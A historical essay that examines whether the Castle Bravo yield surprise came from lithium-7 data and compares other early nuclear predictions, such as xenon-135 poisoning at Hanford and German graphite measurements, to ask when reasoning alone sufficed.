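After the Castle tests, Los Alamos returned to lithium, and Thomas finished his report in July, only four and a half months after Bravo. This was something like a natural experiment, because the laboratory had the same theory and much the same equipment as in February but now had a strong reason to care about lithium-7. If it could get the answer mainly from what it already had, it could probably have done so before the test.

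Thomas inferred tritium production without measuring tritium. He worked out how many neutrons lose a lot of energy in lithium-7 and subtracted those that lose it for other reasons. To show first that few neutrons were disappearing or multiplying, he used measurements by Elizabeth Graves, who had counted the neutrons from a source with and without a lithium shell around it. The ratio was 0.9994 ± 0.0032, so the lithium did not change the number of neutrons, within the error. Reactions that release two or three neutrons therefore had to be rare, and nearly every neutron that interacted with lithium-7 must have bounced off elastically or left the nucleus in an excited level.

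Graves had also found that the cross section for slowing neutrons to below 12 MeV was 490 ± 50 mb. Thomas needed to subtract two amounts from this. One was for collisions that only raise lithium-7 to its lowest excited level, at 0.48 MeV. That is too little energy to split the nucleus, so these collisions make no tritium. M. E. Battat had measured how often they happen by counting the gamma rays, and Thomas attributed about 55 mb of the cross section to them.

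The other deduction was for elastic scattering. Lithium is so light that a neutron hitting it head-on and bouncing straight back keeps only 56 percent of its energy, and in Graves's measurement such a neutron looked the same as one that had excited the nucleus. Thomas assumed that the unexcited nucleus and the 0.48 MeV level have the same basic structure. The unexcited nucleus has twice as many possible orientations of its spin, so he doubled the 55 mb to get 110. The result was

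490 − 55 − 110 = 325 mb

with an uncertainty of 75 mb.

Later in 1954 Wyman measured the tritium directly and confirmed the prediction. *An Integral Experiment to Measure the Tritium Production from 7Li* (Wyman, 1972) gives his result as 310 ± 30 mb. Another direct measurement, reported in *Cross-section measurement for the 7Li(n,n't)4He reaction at 14.74 MeV*, found 301 mb with an error of about 5 percent. The modern standard value is 302 mb.

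Thomas was a little lucky to come so close. His least certain value was the 110 mb, which he thought could be wrong by 50. He considered using the lithium-6 value of 60 mb, which would have given him 375. That would still have shown that Frye's figure was only a small part of the total.

By 1958 Los Alamos had measured the reaction over a wide range of energies. Wyman and Thorpe (1958), in *A Measurement of the Li7(n, n'a)T Cross Section*, obtained these values, among others:

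| Neutron energy (MeV) | Cross section for making tritium (mb) |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 105 ± 15 |
| 5.6 | 340 ± 35 |
| 8.0 | 450 ± 60 |
| 9.6 | 390 ± 40 |
| 14.1 | 310 ± 15 |

Wyman and Thorpe connect the steep rise at low energies with the levels near 4.6 and 6.5 MeV. A neutron needs about 5.3 MeV to excite the 4.6 MeV level, so an analyst with the level data of 1952 could have predicted roughly the energy at which the rise would come. The size of the cross section at each energy had to be measured, and physicists are still not satisfied with the measurements. Forrest lists the reaction as poorly measured for fast neutrons. Kelly (2025) says in slides from Los Alamos that apart from the total cross section, the neutron data for lithium-7 are "in poor shape".

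### Old data or new data

Bates and Chadwick write that Thomas relied predominantly on data that already existed. This is true as of July, but several of his numbers did not exist on 1 March:

| What Thomas used | Value | When it became available |
|---|---|---|
| Energy levels of lithium-7 and how they decay | levels near 4.6 and 6.6 MeV | 1951–52 |
| Total cross section | 1,450 ± 30 mb | 1952 |
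| Production of helium-6, a competing reaction | 9.8 ± 1.1 mb | by 1953 |
| Ratio of neutrons with and without the lithium shell | 1.00 ± 0.01, then 0.9994 ± 0.0032 | by September 1953, then spring 1954 |
| Neutrons slowed below 12 MeV | 590 ± 150 mb, then 490 ± 50 mb | September 1953, then spring 1954 |
| Excitation of the 0.48 MeV level | 75 ± 15 mb | April–May 1954 |
| Elastic scattering that slows neutrons below 12 MeV | 110 ± 50 mb | Thomas's own estimate, July 1954 |

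These dates can support the view that people did not pay enough attention. Rougher versions of the two measurements by Graves already existed in September 1953. If Thomas had used the older figure of 590 mb in the same subtraction, he would have got 425 mb, with an uncertainty of about 160 mb. Even the bottom of that range is around five times Frye's estimate.

Without Battat's measurement, an analyst in 1953 would have had to guess the two deductions, but a rough guess would have been enough. To bring the answer down from 590 to 100 mb, the deductions would have had to total 490 mb, three times what Thomas subtracted. An analyst could therefore have concluded from the rough data of 1953 that lithium-7 probably has a cross section of hundreds of millibarns rather than tens, but nobody seems to have put the data together.

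The same dates can also support the view that data were missing. All three numbers in Thomas's subtraction depended on measurements from the spring of 1954. The rougher figure was less than six months old when Bravo exploded, and it too came from firing 14 MeV neutrons at lithium. An analyst in 1950 would have had the masses and some of the levels but could not have done the subtraction. Thomas also knew which nucleus to study, because the test had drawn attention to it.

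That advantage was probably smaller than it would have been for most nuclei. The designers knew the fuel contained lithium, so anyone checking their prediction had a good reason to look up both isotopes. The research was also under way before Bravo. By the end of 1953, Frye had submitted his paper, Ribe had done his experiment and Graves had begun measuring lithium. Los Alamos might well have had Thomas's answer within a year or so without the test.

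Whether the lithium-7 surprise came from missing data or missing reasoning therefore depends on the date. Until 1953, the available data were enough to recognize that the effect was possible, but its size was unknown mostly because data were missing. In the last six months before Bravo, anyone at Los Alamos could have estimated the size roughly by combining the laboratory's own report with the published energy levels. There was never a similar opportunity with plutonium-240, because Segrè's group measured its effect almost as soon as there was a suitable sample. Whether a better value for lithium-7 would have changed the predicted yield is a separate question.

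### The cost of measuring it

Wyman's direct measurement shows how little Los Alamos needed to settle the matter. He sealed four pieces of ordinary lithium, about 60 milligrams each, in gold capsules and exposed them to 14 MeV neutrons from the same generator that Ribe had used in 1953. The tritium this produced was radioactive enough for its decays to be counted.

Extracting it took some skill. Wyman and Thorpe report that hot lithium reacted explosively with the solder on later capsules and often destroyed the quartz tubes around them. But their method did not depend on any recent discovery. They checked their counter against a type that the chemist Willard Libby had helped develop by 1950.

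Wyman had already tried an even simpler experiment, putting lithium-7 in a small research reactor. He measured an average cross section of 35 millibarns, but he barely trusted the figure because he didn't know the number of neutrons well. Most neutrons in a reactor are too slow to split lithium-7, so this average implied a much larger value for the fast ones. Wyman recalls that the result suggested a few hundred millibarns at some energies below 14 MeV.

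A full-scale test was a very expensive way to learn about lithium-7, and Bravo also exposed people to fallout. It was a poor way to learn because the yield depends on everything in the device at once, so physicists couldn't tell from an unexpected yield which of their numbers was wrong. After Bravo, they still had to find the cross section in the laboratory.

Los Alamos had the neutron source and the counting method by 1952, so it could have made Wyman's measurement well before the test. An analyst could not have worked out the result by reasoning alone, but the energy levels published in 1952 were a good reason to ask for the experiment.

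## Whether lithium-7 explains the yield of Bravo

In March 1954 the Bravo bomb, which contained lithium-7, exploded with more than twice its predicted energy. By July, physicists at Los Alamos had multiplied their figure for how readily lithium-7 makes tritium by more than six. Most writers on Bravo have assumed that the earlier, low figure caused the low prediction. Bates and Chadwick reject this on the basis of new calculations, but the details are not public.

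### Where the explanation came from

The best-known source is Harold Agnew, who was project engineer for Romeo, the second shot in the same series as Bravo, and directed Los Alamos in the 1970s. Richard Rhodes interviewed him in May 1994 while writing *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has the transcript, *Harold Agnew's Interview* (1994). "We had the wrong cross-section," Agnew said. He blamed the technique used by Louis Rosen's group, which looked in photographic emulsion for the tracks of protons knocked loose by neutrons. According to Agnew, it could not detect low-energy reactions, so the group missed the important one entirely.

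Bates and Chadwick found the same explanation in *Dark Sun*, which quotes Agnew, and in Bruce Tarter's history of the Livermore weapons laboratory, *The American Lab*. They also found it in internal Los Alamos documents but don't give their dates, so the explanation may go back to 1954, or people at Los Alamos may have pieced it together years later.

It was reasonable to believe that lithium-7 explained the yield. The fuel contained plenty of it, and the cross section published on the day of the test was several times too low. That error would also make the predicted yield too low, because more tritium means more fusion, which releases more fast neutrons, and these can split uranium as well as lithium-7.

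Agnew had another reason from his own work. Romeo used ordinary lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, and he recalled that it "worked gangbusters". Anyone who thought lithium-7 was inert would have expected a much lower yield. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal and safety arguments over the Large Hadron Collider, says that Romeo's yield of 11 megatons was triple the prediction and attributes this to the same mistake.

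### Reasons for doubt before 2024

Agnew described the wrong reaction when he said that one neutron goes into lithium-7 and two come out, leaving lithium-6. The reaction that makes tritium releases only one neutron, and the neutron counts of spring 1954 showed that reactions releasing extra neutrons are rare in lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* repeats the two-neutron version. Los Alamos had not missed the tritium entirely, since Glenn Frye had submitted his paper reporting some of it more than three months before the test.

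Agnew was talking about events 40 years earlier. He told Rhodes that he didn't remember the names of the shots, and he wasn't sure whether Bravo had yielded ten megatons or fifteen. He then used the episode to argue for funding basic research. He may still have been right about the cause, but his recollection is weak evidence for it.

Other accounts differ on what the designers believed. Brookings says they did not realize how much the lithium fuel would contribute. Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb* says they ignored lithium-7, realized their mistake, and sent a warning that arrived too late. A reader who quoted this passage in a comment on the nuclear historian Wellerstein's blog post *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013) said he had never found the warning in any other document. The closest match in the records that Kunkle and Ristvet cite is the radiotelegram of 18 February, which gave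 the upper limit on the yield eleven days before the test.

Wellerstein replied that "ignored" could not be correct. As he understood it, the designers had planned a test relying on lithium-7 well before Bravo, though they didn't expect good results. He inferred that they must have made at least rough calculations of how it would burn. Los Alamos National Laboratory has sometimes been more cautious than the popular histories. *66 years ago*, a short item it published in 2020, says that the bomb used a new kind of fuel and that scientists miscalculated its yield, but doesn't mention lithium-7.

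That upper limit, about 15 megatons, is a better reason for doubt than any of these discrepancies. If the designers had allowed for lithium-7 in the figure, they had not overlooked it. If they had reached 15 megatons without it, the actual yield did not require an unknown reaction, and their lower estimate of the most probable yield could have come from less favorable assumptions about something else.

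### The recalculation

Bates and Chadwick report that modern Los Alamos computer codes do not support the standard explanation. In their calculations, reactions in lithium-7 "did not contribute very significantly to the yield of Bravo". They agree that the designers' treatment of these reactions was very crude, but they deny that this made the prediction too low by a factor of two. Because the result contradicted what they call "folklore", they asked Livermore to check it. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results.

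The open paper doesn't describe how either laboratory isolated the effect of lithium-7, though the obvious method is to run the calculation with and without its reactions. The paper also doesn't give the calculated yields, so outsiders can't tell how closely the modern codes reproduce the 15 megatons or how large an effect "not very significantly" describes.

Even so, if the statement is correct, it rules out the usual story. Published predictions range from five to seven megatons, so eight to ten of Bravo's 15 megatons were unexpected. To explain all of that, lithium-7 would have had to account for more than half of the yield, which nobody would call insignificant. A contribution of a megaton or two would still be compatible with the statement and could explain a small part of the discrepancy.

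The cross section of lithium-7 at 14 MeV is ten times that of lithium-6, but a comparison at that energy alone exaggerates the importance of lithium-7. Neutrons lose energy as they collide with nuclei, and below about 3 MeV lithium-7 makes no tritium. Lithium-6 is most productive at much lower energies. The values in Bates and Chadwick imply that its cross section has a peak of about 3 b near 0.24 MeV, roughly eight times the highest value lithium-7 reaches at any energy. Bates and Chadwick don't give these differences as the reason lithium-7 mattered so little, but they make the result less surprising.

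Union, the fourth shot of the series, also counts against the standard explanation. Its fuel contained very little lithium-7, yet it yielded 6.9 megatons, about twice the three to four megatons usually given as its forecast. Lithium-7 could hardly have caused this error, which was similar to Bravo's, so the two predictions may have shared some other fault. This is only suggestive, because the devices were different and the errors did not all go the same way. Koon, the shot before Union, yielded far less than expected.

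The published recalculation covers only Bravo. Romeo's lithium contained a larger share of lithium-7, so the isotope may have mattered more there. Agnew could therefore have been partly right about Romeo, his own shot, even if he was wrong about Bravo.

Bates and Chadwick speculate that the calculations made before the test had other faults, perhaps in the equations of state, which give a material's pressure at each density and temperature. They conclude that the true reason "may never be fully understood". Thermonuclear design was changing quickly in the mid-1950s, and few surviving documents explain how the laboratory resolved the discrepancy.

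### How far to trust it

The agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore is good evidence because the laboratories are longtime rivals with separate codes, but their results aren't fully independent. Livermore made its check after Los Alamos had an answer, and the open paper doesn't say whether Rambo knew that answer. The codes also rely on much of the same nuclear data and on the same past tests, so they could share a mistake. That mistake is unlikely to be in the lithium-7 cross section, because physicists have measured it well at 14 MeV.

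The full analysis is in papers that only readers with permission and a security clearance can see. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) describes a Los Alamos project on early fusion research that produced 35 papers for the laboratory's classified journal, *Weapons Review Letters*. Fourteen of them were unclassified and also appeared in a public journal. The restricted papers include Rambo's *An Investigation of the Bravo Surprise*, a new calculation of Union, and a longer study of lithium-7 and the Bravo prediction with three additional authors.

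Chadwick started the project. He was also guest editor of the public issue (Chadwick and Reed, 2024, *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*). Since May 2024 he has been in charge of simulation, computing and theory at Los Alamos, so he is not a detached judge of its codes. But it is hard to see what the laboratory gains from the result, which places the old error somewhere else in its calculations instead of in its nuclear data, and leaves a famous question unanswered.

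No historian or weapons scientist seems to have published a detailed reply. Spivey reports Chadwick's view that the response to the fusion issue, and to an earlier one on fission, has been overwhelmingly positive. But that praise is for the collections as a whole and doesn't verify any one calculation. The publisher's page for Bates and Chadwick at one point showed more than 4,000 views but only three citing articles. People still use the old explanation, as Nielsen did in his 2026 talk.

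The standard explanation, that lithium-7 caused the unexpected yield, is probably wrong. The people best equipped to test it have done so with two sets of codes, and their results count against it. The upper limit and the Union result each give some independent reason to doubt it too. The evidence for it is mainly the coincidence in timing and people's recollections. However, outsiders cannot check the central calculation, and the suggestion about equations of state is much less well supported than the rejection of lithium-7.

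### What this changes

If Bates and Chadwick are right, an analyst who had corrected the lithium-7 cross section with a rough estimate in late 1953 would have barely changed the predicted yield, and would still have been surprised on 1 March. Bravo would then not be an example of an overlooked reaction or a missing nuclear constant.

A different kind of missing data could still explain Bravo's yield. A thermonuclear explosion compresses and heats materials far beyond what any laboratory could achieve in 1954. The designers may have had the wrong equations of state because nobody had measured matter under such conditions. Those measurements would have been much harder to get than the one for lithium-7.

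But the designers may have known the relevant physics and simplified it too much because the computers of the time could not handle a fuller calculation. In that case, a reasoner with far more computing power might have made a better prediction from the existing data. This would support the missing-reasoning view more strongly than the lithium-7 story does. The public evidence doesn't favor either possibility, so Bravo can't settle the argument about what calculation alone could achieve.

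### Learning from a test without understanding it

Bravo was the most heavily instrumented shot of its series because the designers wanted to know whether the device worked as they expected, but the explosion was so large that it destroyed many of the instruments. Even good records might not have identified the fault. When a plausible explanation emerged within months, there was little pressure to keep looking.

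The laboratory could make decisions without knowing the cause. Kunkle and Ristvet describe how Bravo's success made some other designs obsolete. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, and William Ogle canceled the firing of one that was already assembled at the test site. They knew from the test that the new type of device worked, and they didn't need to know why it had worked so well. But a wrong explanation can survive for decades when no decisions depend on it.

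The mistake in predicting Bravo's fallout was in the fallout model, which had not adequately allowed for debris falling from the stratosphere. A shift in the wind is another wrong explanation of the disaster, and it is just as persistent. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the task force's scientists never held this view. On 9 April the task force told the commission that the actual winds had differed little from the forecast. At the heights that mattered, the forecast was off by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

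Hindsight also led an Air Force officer named Lulejian to claim, wrongly, that scaling up the fallout pattern from a small Nevada explosion would have shown Rongelap and Rongerik in danger. He wrote that nobody would then have fired Bravo. The Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory had done this scaling months before the test, and its result, which Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce, shows the inhabited atolls far from any hazardous fallout. The Nevada explosion had yielded 1.1 kilotons, less than a ten-thousandth of Bravo's yield, and had taken place over dry desert soil instead of wet coral. Historians can refute Lulejian because the laboratory's calculation survives, but they have no comparable public record for the yield.

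People sometimes credit reasoning for a conclusion that came from data. In 1942 the physicist Emil Konopinski suggested that tritium would be valuable in a fusion bomb. His colleague Edward Teller later called this an inspired guess, and it was seen that way for decades. Chadwick and Reed report that Konopinski knew of a 1938 experiment, since forgotten, which suggested that deuterium and tritium fuse very readily. Theory at the time gave no real basis for predicting this.

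## Other nuclear predictions and how they fared

Two famous surprises can't show how often physicists' reasoning works. Between 1934 and 1946, the same small community made many other predictions, including several that came true and now seem unremarkable.

### Predictions that held

Bohr and Wheeler's theory was badly wrong about how often uranium splits by itself, but it predicted very well how uranium's isotopes respond to neutrons. In 1939 experimenters knew that slow neutrons could split uranium, but not which isotope was splitting. Bohr and Wheeler concluded that it was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. They also predicted that uranium-238 would hardly split unless the neutron carried at least about 1 MeV of energy.

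They argued that a nucleus that absorbs a neutron gains the energy that binds the neutron to it, and that neutrons bind more tightly in pairs. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, so the new one completes a pair. By modern values this adds about 6.5 MeV, enough to take the nucleus over a fission barrier of roughly 6 MeV. In uranium-238 the new neutron is unpaired and adds only about 4.8 MeV, so it must be moving fast enough to supply the rest.

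Experiments confirmed both predictions. In early 1940 John Dunning at Columbia University tested a tiny sample of separated uranium-235 and showed that this was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Physicists at Wisconsin later found that uranium-238 starts to fission at 1.0 MeV, according to Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos.

A spontaneous fission rate depends exponentially on the barrier, but here Bohr and Wheeler only had to know which of two energies was larger. The two isotopes differ by 1.7 MeV, so an error of a few tenths would not have mattered. The theory did not give uranium-235's cross section for slow neutrons, which Dunning's experiment put at 400 to 500 barns. The modern value is 587 barns.

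Physicists extended the same argument to an element that had not yet been made. *Letter to Leo Szilard*, written by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner on 27 May 1940, raised the possibility of making what we now call plutonium-239 from uranium-238. This isotope would have an odd number of neutrons, like uranium-235, and its extra protons should lower the barrier to fission, so slow neutrons ought to split it. Turner had also drafted a paper for the *Physical Review*, but Szilard persuaded him to keep it secret.

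Others had the idea independently. Joseph Rotblat suggested it in Liverpool around June 1940. That December, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge wrote that the new nucleus would probably be "even more satisfactory as regards fission properties" than uranium-235. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed element 93 in July 1940, apparently not realizing that it decays into element 94 within days. Fritz Houtermans corrected this a year later.

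Seaborg's group isolated element 94 in early 1941 and found that it fissions. Its fission cross section for slow neutrons is about a quarter larger than that of uranium-235. Hanson's objection about lucky theorists is weaker here because several people had separately predicted that element 94 would fission. But they all relied on Bohr and Wheeler's paper, so their agreement mostly shows that the prediction was easy to make from that paper.

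The calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere was correct, even though nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote it up in 1946, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

They instead assumed the worst case, in which any two nitrogen nuclei that met with enough energy would fuse, giving a cross section of about 2 barns, and every fusion would release as much energy as the most dangerous plausible reaction. Then they compared the energy released with the energy that hot electrons radiate away. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was far larger at lower temperatures and smallest at more than a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times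 the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

A safety factor of 1.6 looks uncomfortably small, but it comes from assumptions that exaggerated the danger wherever possible. The report still ends by saying that the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, and it recommends further work. Hundreds of nuclear explosions since then have not ignited the air, which confirms the conclusion but doesn't show how accurate the margin was.

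### Answers already in print

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum that led the British government to take the atomic bomb seriously. They used 10 barns as the cross section of uranium-235 for fission by fast neutrons, but the modern value is 1.2 barns. They seem to have been misled by a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, which was for natural uranium and included all interactions between neutrons and nuclei, not just fission.

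They could have worked out a much better figure from Bohr and Wheeler's article, which they already knew. It reported that Merle Tuve in Washington had measured a fission cross section of 3 mb in natural uranium for neutrons of 0.6 MeV. Uranium-238 barely fissions at that energy, so nearly all the fissions had to come from the rare uranium-235. Multiplying by about 130 to correct for its rarity gives 0.4 b for uranium-235.

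James Chadwick noticed this and realized that 10 b was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's result of 0.4 b was too low, because it is much smaller than the area of the nucleus, about 1.7 b. Bohr expected fission cross sections not to exceed that area, which is correct for fast neutrons. A careful reader could therefore have guessed that the answer lay between 0.4 and 1.7 b. Frisch's first measurement, later in 1940, gave 2.3 b, so for a while the published clues allowed a better estimate than the new experiment did.

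This was a failure of attention, but it partly helped the British project. The inflated number made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, which helped win support for proper measurements.

Physicists also took more than four years to notice fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began splitting uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought they were making elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might instead be breaking into large pieces. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn identified fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

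That speed suggests that physicists could have worked out the theory in 1934. Gamow had already compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid, and measured masses showed that medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than heavy ones, so splitting uranium had to release a great deal of energy. Nobody could have calculated that a slow neutron would be enough to cause the split. But chemists could have tested Noddack's idea with ordinary methods, and better reasoning would have led someone to do so.

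Her colleagues had reason to ignore her suggestion. Every nuclear reaction they had seen removed a small piece from the nucleus or added one, and nothing in their experience suggested that a slow neutron could break a nucleus in half. We also don't know how many other unsupported suggestions they rightly ignored in the same years.

Ord's account of the chain reaction shows how one new fact can make an idea much easier to think of. Between 1933 and 1938 only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. After the news of fission in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week.

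### A coincidence in helium-5

The fusion of deuterium with tritium resembles the lithium-7 case, because masses gave the energy of the reaction but not its rate. Chadwick, Hale and colleagues point out in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) that a Cambridge paper of 1934 contained enough information to calculate an energy release of about 18.3 MeV, compared with the true value of 17.6 MeV. The Cambridge physicists didn't do the calculation, though it would have taken them only a few minutes.

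The rate of deuterium-tritium fusion depends on a coincidence between two energies. When the nuclei meet, they briefly form helium-5, which has an energy level at 16.84 MeV. Even if they are barely moving, they supply 16.79 MeV. This near match creates a resonance, so the nuclei combine very readily. At the energies that matter for fusion, the cross section is about a hundred times that of two deuterium nuclei. To predict this, a theorist would have had to calculate the level to within about 0.1 MeV in 17. Chadwick and colleagues say nobody could have done so without measurements.

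An experiment in 1938 had given a hint, however. Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan fired deuterium nuclei at a target containing deuterium and noticed some neutrons with more than 15 MeV, far too energetic for the reaction he was studying. He inferred that the reaction was producing a little tritium, which was then fusing with more deuterium in the target. Because there could be only a trace of tritium, he concluded that the second reaction must be "exceedingly probable".

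Ruhlig was right about the reaction, but the rate he reported was much too high. He reported about one high-energy event for every thousand ordinary ones, while modern calculations give between one and ten per million. Some of his events may have been protons from a similar reaction involving helium-3, although he still saw some events after putting 4 centimeters of lead in the way. His paper gave good reason to measure the reaction, but its results were a poor basis for estimating the cross section.

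Other physicists cited the paper seven times by 1945, but never for this result. Hans Bethe, whom Ruhlig had acknowledged in it, arranged for physicists at Purdue University to measure the cross section in 1943. They found such a large value that Bethe did not believe them for a time, though their peak of 2.8 barns was below the true peak of 5 barns. In 1945 and 1946, Bretscher and his student Anthony French reached lower energies at Los Alamos and found the hundredfold difference. French recalled seeing so many pulses on the screen that they suspected an electrical fault.

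### Xenon at Hanford

One of John Wheeler's wartime jobs was to imagine what could go wrong with the plutonium reactors at Hanford. In a 1996 recording, *That Xenon and Iodine Business* (Web of Stories), he calls this "looking for things under the bed". Fission produces many kinds of nuclei, and he worried that one of them might absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction.

Dale Babcock, a chemist at DuPont, which built and ran the reactors, recalled the numbers in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. Wheeler had calculated that trouble would begin if any fission product had a cross section above about 150,000 barns. The largest anyone had measured for any nucleus was about 50,000 barns, which looked fairly safe. Xenon-135 turned out to have a cross section of about 3.5 million barns.

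Wheeler and Babcock had visited the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge to look for signs of a growing absorber, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments for the subtle changes at startup and shutdown. Babcock could have insisted, but he didn't want to make enemies there, and in 1986 he was still unsure whether he had been right. The data were missing partly because nobody insisted on getting them. Once physicists knew what to look for, a reactor near Chicago showed the effect in about twelve hours.

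The first Hanford reactor started up on 27 September 1944, but within hours it lost power and shut itself down. It recovered the next day, then failed again. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, Wheeler explains how he inferred the cause from the timing. Fission had to be producing a harmless nucleus that turned into a strong neutron absorber over several hours, and the absorber had to decay over several more. Iodine-135 and xenon-135 fitted this pattern on the chart of known nuclei. Babcock remembered three candidate pairs, with a team calculating the behavior of each.

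Earlier measurements of the half-lives on that chart helped Wheeler to reason so quickly. *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025) goes further, reporting that the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu and Segrè had obtained the necessary data on xenon's absorption before the war. Wu's thesis work identified two radioactive isotopes of xenon, which may well have helped with the half-lives. But if she and Segrè had measured an absorption this large, it is hard to see why Babcock remembered 50,000 b as the record and called xenon's value "completely unheard of".

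Spare capacity saved the reactor. The physicists' calculations called for about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont had built 2,004. Babcock and his colleague George Graves had argued for the extra channels just before the manufacturer shipped the reactor's shielding, and adding them caused a delay of about a week. They told the manufacturing department that many small design changes were using up the margin and that spare capacity was like money in the bank, but they didn't emphasize the unknown absorber.

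Wheeler credits Graves with the Hanford reactor's extra capacity. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) instead credits Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, who added a third to the capacity because chemical engineers normally did. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. A Hanford report, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), supports the view that the designers allowed for strong neutron absorbers without knowing which nuclei they would be.

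The margin was narrow. By Bankoff's account, the reactor settled down with about 1,950 of the roughly 2,000 channels in use. The extra fuel was enough even though the cross section was more than twenty times Wheeler's limit, because each xenon-135 atom can absorb only one neutron before it becomes xenon-136, which absorbs very few. Fission leads to six or seven xenon-135 atoms for every hundred nuclei that split, so xenon-135 can absorb at most six or seven neutrons per hundred fissions. An analyst with a rough idea of how often fission makes each kind of nucleus could have estimated this maximum without knowing the cross section.

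### The German graphite

Early reactors needed a material to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the two practical choices were graphite and heavy water. Germany chose heavy water, which was very scarce. The usual explanation, given in *Piles of piles* (2020), is that in January 1941 Walther Bothe mismeasured how far slow neutrons travel through graphite before it absorbs them. He got about 35 centimeters, when the correct value was about 50. Ord tells a similar story and thinks the quality of graphite shouldn't have been very hard to determine.

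Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account after going through the German reports. Bothe calculated the absorption cross section with the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, L is the distance he measured, and σₛ is the cross section for scattering. He used 4 b for scattering, and the correct figure is 4.93 b. This raised his result for the graphite from 7.7 mb to 9.2 mb. Fermi's group made nearly the same error, because both sides had taken the number from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935.

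The corrected 7.7 mb is still more than twice the value for pure carbon, because the graphite contained boron, an extremely strong neutron absorber. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash. Most of the boron escaped during the burning, so he attributed its absorption to the carbon. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks and also found less than half the boron he expected. Szilard guessed that it was escaping, but the graphite company's physicist disagreed. Chemists didn't fully explain the loss until the 1950s.

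Existing data could have improved Bothe's figure for carbon. A Cambridge measurement had given a scattering value of 4.8 b, and a few months later Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found boron in the German graphite. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had averaged the two scattering measurements and allowed for Hanle's boron, he would have got 5.0 mb for carbon, close to the 4.9 mb the Americans were using.

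A more accurate measurement of carbon's neutron absorption would not have given Germany better graphite. The Americans succeeded with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and Germany had nothing comparable. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron contamination and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Park and colleagues consider this a reasonable decision for a country that was also short of coke for making steel.

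### When reasoning was enough

With the two famous surprises included, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Had anyone raised the possibility? | Had anyone foreseen the size? | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uranium isotope slow neutrons split, 1939 | Yes | Yes, for the energy required | Nothing essential |
| Fission of plutonium-239, 1940 | Yes, in several countries | Roughly | A sample, for exact values |
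| Igniting the atmosphere, 1946 | Yes | Only an upper limit, which was enough | The nitrogen cross section, which wasn't needed |
| Fast fission of uranium-235, 1940 | Yes | No, about eight times too high | Attention to a published result |
| Fission itself, 1934–38 | Yes, Noddack | No | Reasoning, and a chemical test |
| Deuterium-tritium fusion, 1938–46 | Yes, Ruhlig | No | A direct measurement |
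| Xenon-135, 1944 | Yes, as an unknown absorber | No | A careful test in a working reactor |
| German graphite, 1941 | Yes | Partly | Purer coke, and the chemistry of boron |
| Plutonium-240, 1944 | Yes, Seaborg | No | A sample from a reactor |
| Lithium-7, 1954 | Yes, by late 1953 | No, about six times too low | Data until 1953, then attention |

Someone had raised the possibility in every case, but physicists estimated the size of the effect correctly, or closely enough, in only three. In those three, they only needed to know which of two energies was larger, or whether a reaction could release enough energy to make up for what it lost, not an exact number. Nuclear masses are good evidence on such questions because they give energies to within a small fraction of an MeV.

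Predicting rates was much harder, although the area of the nucleus was sometimes a useful limit. James Chadwick used it to correct Frisch and Peierls, and Teller and his colleagues relied on it for nitrogen. But the limit works only for particles that are heavy or fast enough. In quantum mechanics, a slow, light particle spreads out like a wave and can react with a nucleus it would otherwise miss. The rule that gives 2 b for nitrogen gives less than 1 b for deuterium and tritium, whose cross section reaches 5 b. For the slowest neutrons, the wave is so large that quantum mechanics permits cross sections of more than 10 million b.

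Wheeler knew this physics as well as anyone. The record cross section of 50,000 b was a weak reason to feel safe, because it depended on which nuclei people had happened to measure. Reasoning alone would not have given him xenon's cross section, but he could have recognized how little he knew. The sensible response was to press for a measurement and leave room for error. DuPont did leave room for error, partly out of habit.

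### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Ten cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. They leave out most of the predictions that worked, such as one about the Hanford startup. Before xenon poisoned the reactor, physicists had calculated how many channels of fuel it would need to start, using cross sections they had measured at almost no power. Bankoff calls the accuracy of that calculation a triumph.

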